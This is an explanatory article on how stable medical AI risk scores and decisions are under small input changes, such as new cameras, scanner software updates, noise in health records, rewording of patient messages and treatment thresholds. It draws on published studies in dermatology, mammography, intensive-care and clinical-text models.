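Some changes can be large even when the median is small. The middle half of the changes spanned 0.035, so the largest quarter were all at least that big. Some patients' scores are also very close to the threshold. A lesion that scores 0.20 is only 0.009 away, so even a typical change can flip the decision.

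A lesion counts as flipped if any one of its altered versions crosses the threshold, so the share that flips also depends on how many versions are tested. With ten versions and an independent 1.7% chance of a flip for each, 15.8% of lesions would flip at least once, the same share as 16 of 101. Versions of one photograph are not independent, so the chance for each would have to be higher to produce the same total. Similarly, a lesion photographed four times has more chances of getting conflicting results than one photographed twice. Clinics may also photograph a lesion both with and without a dermoscope, a magnifier with its own light, so some of the 24 lesions may have had quite different views.

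These flips can occur even when L is small in pixel terms. Turning a photograph by 90 degrees doesn't affect the diagnosis, but it changes almost every pixel. If the typical difference is 0.1 per pixel on a 512 by 512 image, the ℓ2 distance is about 51, and an L of 0.002 lets the score move by 0.1. A guarantee based on pixel distance is therefore of little use against a change of camera angle. A developer can learn more by measuring the change in score per degree of rotation, just as one would measure it per µmol/L of creatinine.

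Small changes to an image can still flip the decisions of newer products. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial network on 2,744 images of 385 lesions, taken under standardised conditions with varying zoom and rotation. The score changed by 0.102 on average, and the predicted class changed in 7.5% of cases.

The team describes this as high robustness, partly because the intraclass correlation was 0.872. This statistic is roughly the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between lesions rather than between images of the same lesion. The remaining 12.8% comes from differences between images of the same lesion, so the typical standard deviation for one lesion is √0.128, or 36%, of the standard deviation of all scores. When most lesions score near 0 or 1, the correlation can be high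 even if decisions about the few near the threshold flip often.

The 7.5% also can't be compared directly with the 30% from 2021, because it is a share of images and the older figure is a share of lesions. The Heidelberg team had about seven images per lesion, or six repeats after the first. If each repeat had an independent 7.5% chance of a different class, 37% of lesions would change at least once. Flips probably cluster in lesions near the threshold, which would make the true share lower, but the 7.5% alone doesn't show that the newer network is more stable.

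A change of phone had a larger effect in *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology* (Marsden, Morgan and colleagues, 2023), a study of DERM, a skin-cancer product that UK clinics have used since 2020. Clinicians photographed the same lesions with three phones and the same type of magnifying lens. DERM gave two photos of a lesion the same label in 72.9% of cases when both came from iPhones, but in only 60.3% and 61.7% of cases when one came from the Samsung.

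DERM compares the score for each disease with a separate threshold and returns the most serious disease whose score passes. Having several thresholds creates more points at which the label can change, but not every change alters care, since both labels may lead to an urgent referral. The choice of phone hardly affected how well DERM ranked lesions. Its ranking score for squamous cell carcinoma among biopsied lesions ranged from 0.85 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it detected 86.4% of atypical moles with one iPhone and 38.1% with the Samsung.

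Data from cervical screening show more fully which decisions change. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy including HPV genotyping* compared an algorithm's results on two photographs per woman, taken at one visit with the same phone model. The table gives the number of women with each pair of results.

| First photograph | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer or worse |
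|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer or worse | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The results agreed for 722 of 920 women, or 79%, and only 23 women moved all the way between normal and precancer. If a clinic treats only women in the most serious category, the decision flips for 75 women, or 8%. But those 75 make up nearly a third of the 245 women who reached that category on at least one photograph, and their treatment would have depended on which photograph the nurse used.

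*The development of "automated visual evaluation" for cervical cancer screening* says that a screening algorithm, like a thermometer, should give consistent readings for the same person, and warns that results for equivocal images are especially likely to change. *Improving the repeatability of deep learning models with Monte Carlo dropout* found that averaging several predictions for each image makes the results more repeatable.

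Some image models do well on these tests. Ataraxis Breast RISK estimates the chance that breast cancer will return, partly from digital images of tissue slides. In *Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97 between two laboratories with different scanners, and every patient whose risk group changed was near the threshold. A slide is easier to image consistently than a mole on a moving patient. Ataraxis Breast RISK also rejects slides that are blank or have too little tumour.

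Developers can now get some of their replicate images from the ISIC Archive's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, which holds 117 series of five photographs taken one after another. The series come from a study of two commercial networks.

### A new scanner or a software update

Two images of a living patient may differ partly because of breathing or movement. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026) removed that possibility by X-raying an artificial breast with a lesion inside. At normal clinical settings, the AI risk score for this unchanging lesion averaged 42, with a standard deviation of 9. If the scores follow a bell curve and a clinic acts on scores of 50 or higher, about 19% of exposures would trigger action, and two exposures of the same lesion would lead to different decisions about 30% of the time.

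The scores in that experiment scatter in both directions, but a scanner update can push every patient's score the same way. In the Grampian region of Scotland, four mammography machines received a software upgrade at different times, and after each upgrade a commercial AI tool marked far more women for recall. At a fixed threshold, its monthly recall rate rose from 8.3–13.2% before the upgrades to 23.8–38.6% afterwards. Nobody had changed the AI, and the recall rate of the radiologists who read the same mammograms hardly changed. To keep the tool's recall rate steady, its developer had to raise the threshold from 0.27 to 0.43, which suggests the upgrade had added about 0.16 to scores in that range.

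Replicate pairs from one machine can't reveal this problem, because the same software produces both images. The limit that L places on the flip rate still holds, but a hospital can't calculate it without knowing how much the next software upgrade will change the images.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar difference between two scanner models from one manufacturer. Google's mammography system would have recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older scanner and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer one. The two scanners imaged different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap.

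The team then ran the system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. They had chosen its thresholds using mammograms from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks, it marked 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team raised the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The system ranked mammograms by risk as well as it had in the older data, so checking the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. Kelly and colleagues point to newer scanners and changes in the mix of patients as among the causes.

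Such shifts are hard to avoid because there are so many software versions. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* lists at least nine versions for one manufacturer's machines in a single mammography dataset. The dataset includes 712 studies from version 1.7 and 1,015 from version 1.8, the versions used before and after the Grampian upgrade.

When a skin-cancer model is used with another type of camera, its decisions can also worsen more than its ranking of cases. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on dermoscope images and tested it on smartphone photographs. Its macro-F1, an average across diagnoses that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 74.27% to 54.92%, while its ranking held up comparatively well. The two sets of images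 show different lesions, so the drop also reflects differences between patients.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* notes that commercial mammography models receive regular updates. As with any refitted model, a new version can give the same mammogram a different score.

Instability can also arise before scoring, because some scanners use AI to build an image from raw measurements. AuntMinnieEurope's *Diagnostic errors may stem from AI-based reconstructions* reports that researchers found such methods highly unstable under small changes in their input. The Lipschitz constants of successive steps multiply, so if a reconstruction can magnify differences by a factor of 20 and the diagnostic model has an L of 0.05, the bound for the whole chain is 1.

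### The same photograph, scored five times

General-purpose models can give different answers for the same image. *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs* reports a test in which three models estimated the share of each image that was burned skin, five times per photograph with the same instructions. The median gap between a model's highest and lowest estimates for one photograph was 25 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Fable 5.

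If a model can give the same photograph different scores each time it is asked, no Lipschitz constant can describe its score, because Lipschitz continuity requires identical inputs to receive identical scores. The average of many answers to the same photograph could still be Lipschitz, but a clinician who asks once doesn't see that average.

When the models estimated the burned share of the patient's whole body surface, the gaps were smaller, at 2.6, 1.3 and 1.0 points. Even gaps this small can affect treatment. The Parkland formula, a common starting point for fluid treatment after a major burn, gives 4 ml per kilogram of body weight for each percentage point burned. For an 80 kg adult, a difference of 2.6 points changes the first day's fluids by about 830 ml.

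## Where smoothness fails in models that read health records and clinical text

Unlike a pixel value, much of a health record can't change by a small amount. A diagnosis code is either present or absent, a blood test result is either recorded or missing, and a patient's message either contains a word or doesn't. Besides measurement noise, models that read records and text therefore have to handle changes that a clinician would hardly notice but that greatly alter the input.

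### Noise that flipped one decision in ten

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed RISED as a set of checks to run before a hospital starts using a model. They first tried it on 10,000 synthetic patients, each with 20 variables, including age, previous admissions and nine yes-or-no entries for chronic conditions. They trained a tree ensemble with XGBoost on 8,000 of these patients and tested it on the other 2,000, using a decision threshold of 0.50.

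The model looked excellent on the usual measure of performance, with an AUROC of 0.961. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The team then added random noise to the test records at two strengths, 5% and 10%, to imitate variation between laboratories. Separately, they multiplied every patient's age by 1.05 or 1.06 to imitate a change in how a hospital records it. The stronger noise flipped 10.1% of decisions and the weaker noise about 10%. The mildest perturbation, one of the age changes, flipped 2.5%. Multiplying by 1.05 turns an 80-year-old into an 84-year-old, so some of those flips may be appropriate. The order of the patients hardly changed under any perturbation, with a rank correlation always above 0.95, where 1 means two orderings are identical.

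Most of the flips that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured appear to have come from large movements in the score, although they conclude that the instability is concentrated in patients near the threshold. Only 3.6% of the scores were within 0.05 of the threshold. Even if the stronger noise flipped all of those patients, it also flipped another 6.5% of all patients, whose scores must have moved by more than 0.05. We can therefore infer from the published numbers that at least 64% of the flips came from movements of more than 0.05.

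The flip rate barely rose between the two noise levels, which could mean that the score has steps. With a smooth score, doubling the noise roughly doubles the movement in the scores, and the flip rate should rise with it. But suppose a tree splits on whether a patient has had fewer than 1 previous admission. Noise of any strength pushes about half of the patients with exactly 1 admission below that cutoff. The team describe their noise as isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, so they probably added it to the counts and the yes-or-no entries too. Real records contain only whole numbers of admissions, so flips of this kind would be a product of the test.

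They also ran the test on two other kinds of model.

| Model | AUROC | Average flip rate over the four perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.961 | 6.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.963 | 2.7% |
| Random forest | 0.955 | 1.9% |

An infinite L rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how often decisions will flip. The random forest is a tree ensemble with an infinite L, like XGBoost, yet it flipped the fewest decisions, probably because its steps are smaller. It averages 300 trees, so crossing a split in one of them can move the score by at most 1/300, or 0.0033. XGBoost adds its trees together and has no such limit.

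The team generated the outcome in the synthetic data from a logistic function of the variables plus random noise, so each patient's true risk changes smoothly with the numeric inputs. The jumps in the XGBoost score therefore did not match any jumps in true risk. They also did not make the model more accurate than logistic regression, which ranked patients slightly better.

### The diabetes model that hardly ever flipped

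The same procedure gave very different results on six real datasets. One dataset covers 99,492 hospital stays by people with diabetes, and the goal, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Diabetes 130-US Hospitals for Years 1999-2008* (2014), is to predict who will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The average flip rate on this dataset was 0.0004, or about 8 of the 19,899 stays in the test set. Its model was the most stable but also the weakest, with an AUROC of only 0.636.

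This could have happened because the scores barely moved or because few of them were near 0.50. Other published figures suggest that few were near 0.50. The model's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), was 0.096. A model could get the same result by giving every patient a probability of 11% in a group where 11% are readmitted. A model that ranks patients this weakly probably gives most of them scores near 11%.

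The threshold test, which changed up to 49.1% of decisions, supports this reading. Few patients had high scores, so the largest change must have come at 0.10, the lowest threshold tried. About half of the patients therefore scored between 0.10 and 0.50, and nearly all the others scored below 0.10.

The other datasets fit the same explanation. The table lists the five for which the team give the share of people with the outcome.

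| Dataset | People with the outcome | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 2024 interview survey | 7.5% | 1.1% |
| Diabetes, 2023 interview survey | 11.2% | 1.7% |
| Diabetes, 2021–2023 examination survey | 13.1% | 2.7% |
| Heart disease, 2024 telephone survey | 21.1% | 3.6% |
| Synthetic patients | 30.0% | 6.4% |

Across the five datasets, the flip rate rises with each increase in how common the outcome is. If the threshold stays at 0.50, a more common outcome puts more scores close to it, so more flips would be expected. Five datasets that differ in many other ways can't prove that this is the cause.

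A hospital is unlikely to use a threshold of 0.50 for an outcome that affects one patient in nine, because it would flag almost nobody. A threshold of 0.10 would fall in the middle of the scores. Suppose 20% of patients scored within 0.01 of it, and a perturbation moved each score by a random amount of up to 0.01 in either direction. The decision would flip for a quarter of those patients, or 5% of all patients, which is more than 100 times the published rate of 0.0004 at the 0.50 threshold.

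Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that their flip rate depends on the chosen perturbations as well as on the model. They treat random noise as a baseline and recommend testing the changes that a particular hospital will go through, such as a new version of its diagnosis codes or a switch of laboratory units. The choice matters because RISED averages the flip rate over all the perturbations and passes a model if the average is below 5%. XGBoost failed on the synthetic patients at 6.4%, but adding four more perturbations as mild as the mildest one would have lowered its average to about 4.5%, and it would have passed. The published confidence interval, 5.8% to 7.0%, reflects only the choice of patients, not the choice of perturbations.

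### Worst-case changes to laboratory values

Worst-case searches work on records as well as on images. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, ran one on a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive-care records. Each record has 19 laboratory values and vital signs at 48 hourly points, or 912 entries. The model, a neural network that reads the hours in sequence, had an AUROC of 0.909.

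The search reversed the model's prediction for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive, by changing about 3% of the entries (27 of 912). No entry changed by more than 15% of its variable's range. Reversing a correct prediction of death required larger changes.

The team ranked the variables by how much the search relied on them.

| Rank | From survival to death | From death to survival |
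|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | Creatinine |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide in the blood | Sodium |
| 3 | Bicarbonate | Lactate |
| 4 | Glucose | Bicarbonate |
| 5 | Creatinine | Blood acidity (pH) |

Temperature ranked last or next to last in both directions. In the two patients the team examined in detail, recent entries mattered more than older ones.

The ranking multiplies the largest change the search made to a variable by the share of patients in whom the search changed it. A variable can therefore rank highly because the search had to change it a lot, so a high rank does not mean that the score has a steep slope in that variable. A developer who wants to know how far a sodium error of 2 mmol/L moves the score still has to measure that directly.

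Many of the 27 entries may also be impossible to change separately. Laboratories don't measure creatinine every hour, so the team filled the gaps with averages from the same patient's other hours. A real error in one blood sample would alter both the measured hour and the filled-in hours, but the search could alter any hour alone. As with images, the search doesn't show how often an ordinary error would change a prediction.

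### When nobody has ordered the test

Blanks in a record carry information, because clinicians order tests for patients who worry them. A model can learn this and raise the score of anyone who has had a lactate test, whatever the result.

The earlier sepsis model has a weight of 1.2 per mmol/L of lactate and fills in 1.5 mmol/L for a missing test. Suppose its marker for a measured lactate has a weight of 0.8. A patient without a test scores 8%, below the hospital's threshold of 10%. A nurse then sends a sample, and the result is exactly 1.5. The lactate value in the model is the same as before, but the marker doubles the score to 16% and the alert fires. The result would have to be below about 1.04 mmol/L to keep the patient under the threshold.

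The higher score may be justified as long as the test reflects a clinician's concern. But if the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone on admission, every patient who would previously have had no test gains 0.8 on the log-odds scale. Among those whose result is 1.5, everyone who would have scored between 4.8% and 10% now triggers an alert, even though they are no sicker than before.

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) studies how well predictions of death in intensive care carry over when measurement conditions change. It cites Tohyama's 2026 comparison of two intensive-care databases, which linked variables describing the measurement process to larger differences between the databases. A model that relies on who gets tested may therefore be particularly hard to move from one hospital to another.

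Old results cause a similar jump when they expire. Many systems use the latest value from the past 24 hours and fall back on a typical value after that. Suppose a patient's creatinine was 240 µmol/L at 7 a.m. yesterday, the fallback is 90, and the model gives creatinine a weight of 0.01 per µmol/L. At 7:01 this morning the log-odds drop by 1.5, which lowers a score of 20% to 5%, and the alert disappears because nobody has repeated the test.

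A limit on the slope for lactate or creatinine does not prevent a jump in the score in either case. The jump's size depends on the marker's weight or on the gap between the last result and the fallback value, and a developer has to test those changes separately.

### The same illness under another code

Hospitals also change how they record patient information. Bellibatlu and colleagues give three examples: a diagnosis entered in less detail, a laboratory result in different units, and a chronic condition that a slightly different database query finds or misses.

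The largest change of this kind in the United States came in October 2015, when hospitals replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10. Unspecified acute kidney failure went from 584.9 to N17.9. The diabetes records end in 2008, so a model trained on their diagnosis codes would have weights only for ICD-9 codes. If such a model gave 584.9 a weight of 1 on the log-odds scale and nobody translated the new codes, a patient with kidney failure who should score 20% would score 8.4%. The same error would affect every patient with that diagnosis at once.

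Translation tables prevent the worst of this, but they can't always be exact. When one old code corresponds to several new ones, someone has to decide which new codes the model should treat as the same illness as the old one, and hospitals may decide differently.

Worst-case searches are harder to interpret when they change medical codes than when they change laboratory values. If a search adds heart failure to a record, the record now describes a sicker patient, and a higher score may be correct. *SurvAttack* (2024), which tests models that predict the time until an event, uses a medical classification to guide its code changes. According to the paper, keeping these changes consistent with the patient's history and with clinical reality is a major challenge.

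### Typing errors, homophones and missing words

Free text can vary in even more ways. Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain typing errors. They tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT (a smaller model for medical text) on up to three tasks each: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease, and answering questions about clinical notes.

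They misspelled words, replaced them with homophones ("disease" became "decease"), or deleted them, making each kind of change at three levels. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 cases, but it fell by more than half in 15.

Those 270 cases overlap because the same combination of model, task and change counts once for each performance measure, such as accuracy and recall. Counting each combination once leaves 72.

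| Change to the text | Improved | Fell by under 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Homophones | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Deleting words hurt performance the most, but it is also the least fair test of stability. Unlike a misspelling, a deletion can remove a symptom from the message entirely, so a different answer may be correct for the text that remains. The error levels were also high. Typing errors affected 10% of characters at the lowest level and 50% at the highest, far more than a tired patient is likely to make. Of the 15 largest drops in the full count, 12 came from the tweets, the least clinical of the three tasks.

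One of the improvements involved an abstract about gallbladder cancer. The model first classified it as a tumour, which counted as wrong because the dataset labelled it digestive disease. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model switched to digestive disease and was marked correct. The abstract fits both labels, so the score rose because the garbling hid the most important fact in the text.

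Steady accuracy can also hide many flips. If misspellings turn 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right among 1,000 abstracts, accuracy stays the same even though 100 answers have changed. Joshi and colleagues measured performance, so their figures don't include a flip rate.

### The tone of a patient's message

Rewriting a clinical text can change how a patient sounds while keeping every symptom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how people and language models respond to such rewrites. The researchers started from 800 clinical texts and asked a language model to swap or remove the patient's gender, make the patient sound unsure, or add "colorful language". They collected 28,800 readings by models and 7,200 by people, with the reader answering yes-or-no questions about treatment each time.

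*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of rewrite on a larger scale, using 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases. Five models and ten physicians judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original text counted as the right answer. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so none could recognise a patient and repeat an earlier answer.

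On the original texts, GPT-4o agreed with the majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the texts in colourful language cut its accuracy by 10.11 points. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.91 points, while MedGemma-27B, a medical model that started with the lowest accuracy, lost at most 3.62 points under any rewrite.

Some rewrites may have changed the clinical picture as well as the tone. To check, the team kept only the cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the rewrite, and compared each rewritten text with its original. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the four kinds of rewrite. The last column also includes the decision about managing at home.

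| | In-person visit | Test or referral | All three decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −2.5 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −16.3 | −15.6 | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.5 | −19.5 | −14.2 |

When an answer can only be yes or no, every flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so the flip rate is at least as large as the net loss. Qwen2.5-32B must have changed its answer on visits in at least 16.3% of comparisons. MedGemma-27B's loss of 0.2 points could reflect almost no flips or many that cancelled out.

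The physicians' row is less informative than it looks because the team chose cases in which the physicians' majority hadn't changed, which nearly guarantees a figure close to zero. The models' rows don't have this problem. The team also points out that an unchanged majority doesn't prove that two texts are medically equivalent, since a physician might recommend a visit in both cases for different reasons.

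The errors also tended toward unnecessary care. Most of the models recommended it more often than physicians did, and the rewrites often made this worse. A hospital that used such a model to sort messages could end up with more appointments because some patients write more vividly than others.

All five models are older than those hospitals can buy now. Newer models may well be steadier, but two current models gave widely scattered estimates for the burn photographs, which is a reason to measure steadiness rather than assume it.

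### The same message, sent twice

A model that reads health records gives the same input the same score unless the developer retrains it. Retraining can change the score, but more training data reduces this variation. When Miller and Blume retrained two-layer neural networks, the scores of patients with a true risk between 10% and 20% spread over an interval 0.32 wide with 500 training patients and 0.10 wide with 5,000.

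A language model can give different answers to the same message even without retraining, because it usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities it calculates. If the probability of answering "yes, this patient needs a visit" is 60%, two nurses who submit the same message have a 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, chance of getting different answers. If the probability of "yes" is 90%, that chance is still 18%.

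As with the burn photographs, the average over many answers could still be a smooth function of the input. But the nurses see only a yes or a no, so they can't calculate a margin.

Gourabathina and colleagues reduced this randomness by asking each model three times and taking the majority answer. This works well when a model's answers are fairly consistent. If it gives one answer with 90% probability, two such majority votes disagree only 5% of the time. At 60%, they disagree 46% of the time, almost as often as single answers do.

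Random variation in a model's answers complicates any test of wording. If 8% of answers change after a rewrite, but 6% change when researchers send the original text again, the rewrite explains little of the instability. A study that reports flips should include repeat runs on unchanged text. Random variation has less effect on measurements of net accuracy loss, because it affects the original and rewritten text alike and mostly cancels out in the average.

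A developer can set a language model to always take the most probable word instead of choosing at random. For a one-word yes-or-no answer, this puts a threshold at 50%, so a message with a 51% probability of "yes" gets a yes, and a rewording that lowers the probability to 49% gets a no. Models that write out their reasoning first have a threshold at every word, and a different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. Even identical messages may get different answers, because computers round the results of additions, and a server that handles several requests at once may add the same numbers in a different order. This changes the last digits, which can flip the choice when two words are almost tied.

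## When the patient's risk really does jump

A score that jumps after a small change in the input is wrong only if the patient's risk has not jumped too. Many stability arguments rest on the assumption that the risk stays about the same, because the body usually changes gradually.

### The case for gradual change

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out reasons for this assumption. They create training data for software that recommends treatments by joining the start of one patient's record to the end of another's, at a point where the two patients were in similar states. The joined record is realistic only if similar patients who receive the same treatment go on to similar states. They write this as a Lipschitz condition:

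‖F(s, a) − F(s′, a)‖ ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here s and s′ are the two patients' states, a is the treatment, and F gives the next state. The method looks for pairs of states with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the states are exactly proportional. If the states are scaled to length 1, they are at most 0.32 apart, and the next states are at most 0.32L apart.

Shin and colleagues assume continuity mainly because the body regulates itself, so a slight rise in blood glucose usually brings a gradual correction. The patient states also consist of vital signs and laboratory values, which reflect many smaller processes at once and tend to change gradually. Safety limits on treatment make extreme effects less likely, and an earlier model of clinical time series performed well under the same assumption. Shin and colleagues concede that the assumption may not hold in every clinical field.

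Self-regulation can also hide danger. A bleeding patient's blood pressure may stay close to normal while the body compensates, then fall quickly once it no longer can. Shortly before the fall, it may look much like a healthy person's, even though the patient's next hour will be very different.

The condition also applies only to the patient's next state, so a risk score can still jump. NEWS2 adds 2 points between 20 and 21 breaths a minute, however gradually the patient's breathing speeds up. And the condition compares only patients who receive the same treatment a. Two nearly identical patients on either side of a treatment threshold may receive different treatments, and their outcomes can then differ sharply even if F is smooth for each treatment.

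### Jumps that treatment creates

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for such jumps in death rates. They used records of pneumonia patients from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive-care stays at one Boston hospital. The latest version, MIMIC-IV, supplied records of 76,540 hospitalisations.

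Their generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds the curves to get the log-odds of death. Anyone can therefore inspect the curve for creatinine separately, with the other recorded variables already accounted for. The team built the curves from decision trees, which can reproduce a sudden step that a smoother model would blur.

Curves built from decision trees have steps even where the risk is smooth, so a visible step is weak evidence of a real jump. To test for a real discontinuity, the team replaced each step with a straight line between its neighbours and measured how much worse the line fit the recorded deaths. They also tested for paradoxical risk, where the curve peaks and then falls as a measurement becomes more abnormal, but ignored valleys because these usually mark a healthy range. They resampled the data 100 times to estimate how uncertain each curve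 was.

Among the pneumonia patients, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg. Patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death than those without, and patients with a history of chest pain had odds more than 30% lower. Asthma is unlikely to protect anyone from pneumonia, and Lengerich and colleagues think these patients did better because they often received more aggressive care.

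APACHE II, a standard intensive-care score, assigns more risk as creatinine rises. In MIMIC-IV, however, risk peaked at 3 to 5 mg/dL (about 265 to 440 µmol/L) and dropped sharply at higher levels. Lengerich and colleagues report that it fell below the risk of patients with healthy creatinine. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Similarly, in all three versions of MIMIC, patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L had a lower risk than patients at 145. Patients with very high sodium also received more water and electrolytes.

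These matching patterns suggest that treatment lowered the risk, but they don't prove it. People on long-term dialysis often have very high creatinine, and they may be less acutely ill than people whose kidneys have just failed. Lengerich and colleagues say that only prospective studies could establish the cause, and that sparse data may explain some of the apparent jumps.

### Why a smoother curve can still mislead

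Suppose the risk of death without treatment is 5% times the patient's creatinine in mg/dL, and the risk with treatment is 15% at any level. Treatment then helps everyone above 3 mg/dL. If the hospital treats patients only from 4 mg/dL upwards, a model trained on its records learns a risk that climbs to 20% just below 4 and drops to 15% at 4.

Now suppose doctors follow the rule loosely, so that the share of patients they treat rises steadily from 0% at 3 mg/dL to 100% at 5 mg/dL.

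| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk without treatment | Share treated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 15% |
| 6 | 30% | 100% | 15% |

The observed risk no longer jumps. Its slope never exceeds 5 percentage points per mg/dL, the same Lipschitz constant as the risk without treatment. But a gate with a 16% threshold would flag patients between about 3.2 and 4.8 mg/dL and clear a patient at 6 mg/dL, who has a 30% risk of death without treatment. A hospital that used this score to decide whom to treat would withhold treatment from the patients who need it most.

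In simulations by Lengerich and colleagues, strict rules produced jumps and loosely followed rules produced humps. Smoothing a model's score would turn a jump into a slope, but it would not separate patients who were never in danger from those whom treatment saved. It would also remove the most visible sign of the problem. To fix the problem, the developer has to account for who received treatment.

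### A disputed jump at 1,500 grams

Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a jump in recorded outcomes is real. Doctors classify newborns under 1,500 grams as having very low birth weight, and some hospitals give these babies extra care, such as routine ultrasound scans of the brain. In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care*, Almond, Doyle and colleagues (2008) used this cut-off to measure the benefit of the extra care. They quote a 1985 report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, that attributes the cut-off to convention rather than biology. Babies just below and just above it should therefore be almost equally healthy, so a difference in deaths should reflect their care.

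In US birth records from 1983 to 2002, babies just below the cut-off were less likely to die within a year than those just above it, even though lighter babies are usually more likely to die. Mortality was 5.5% just above the cut-off and about 1 percentage point lower just below it. Hospital records from five states showed that babies just below the cut-off cost about $4,000 more to treat, on top of an average of $40,000.

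Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, argued that the way hospitals weigh babies explained the difference in deaths. Recorded weights pile up at multiples of 100 grams and at whole ounces, partly because some hospitals have less precise scales. Babies with these round weights were less healthy on average. Both 1,500 grams and 53 ounces (1,503 grams) count as above the cut-off, so babies recorded at those two weights raised the death rate above it.

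The team repeated the original analysis, which covers births within 85 grams of the cut-off, and then left out the round weights.

| Births included | Number of births | Difference in one-year mortality below the cut-off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 202,078 | −0.95 |
| No multiples of 100 grams | 198,534 | −0.54 |
| No multiples of 100 grams or whole ounces | 53,974 | 0.00 |

They also found apparent benefits just below most other multiples of 100 grams between 1,000 and 3,000. Most of these weights have no medical significance, so the method was producing effects where none should exist.

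But leaving out the round weights removes nearly three-quarters of the births and makes the result much less certain. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.50 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +1 and still includes the original −0.95. The 2010 paper concluded that the classification had no effect on deaths. The version published in 2011, *Saving Babies?*, says only that the sensitivity of the results weakens confidence in them. The original team's response, *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2012), restates their finding of large jumps in care at the cut-off.

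Neither side attributes the jump to a sudden biological change at 1,500 grams. But a tree ensemble trained on these records could still learn to assign a higher risk to a baby recorded at 1,503 grams than to one at 1,502, because the first weight is more likely to come from a coarse scale.

### Cut-offs that mark the middle of a study

Medical journals publish many cut-offs that separate patients with good and bad prospects. In *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014) found a simpler explanation for many of these cut-offs than a jump in risk. They reviewed heart-failure studies that tested a cut-off for peak oxygen uptake during exercise, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, or the level of a hormone called BNP.

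For oxygen uptake, 18 of 33 studies found that their cut-off predicted survival, but these cut-offs ranged from 10 to 18 ml per kilogram per minute. They had a correlation of 0.86 with the average uptake of each study's patients. The correlations for the other two measurements were 0.90 and 0.86. In the 15 studies where the oxygen cut-off did not predict survival, it was about three times as far from the patients' average as in the studies where it did.

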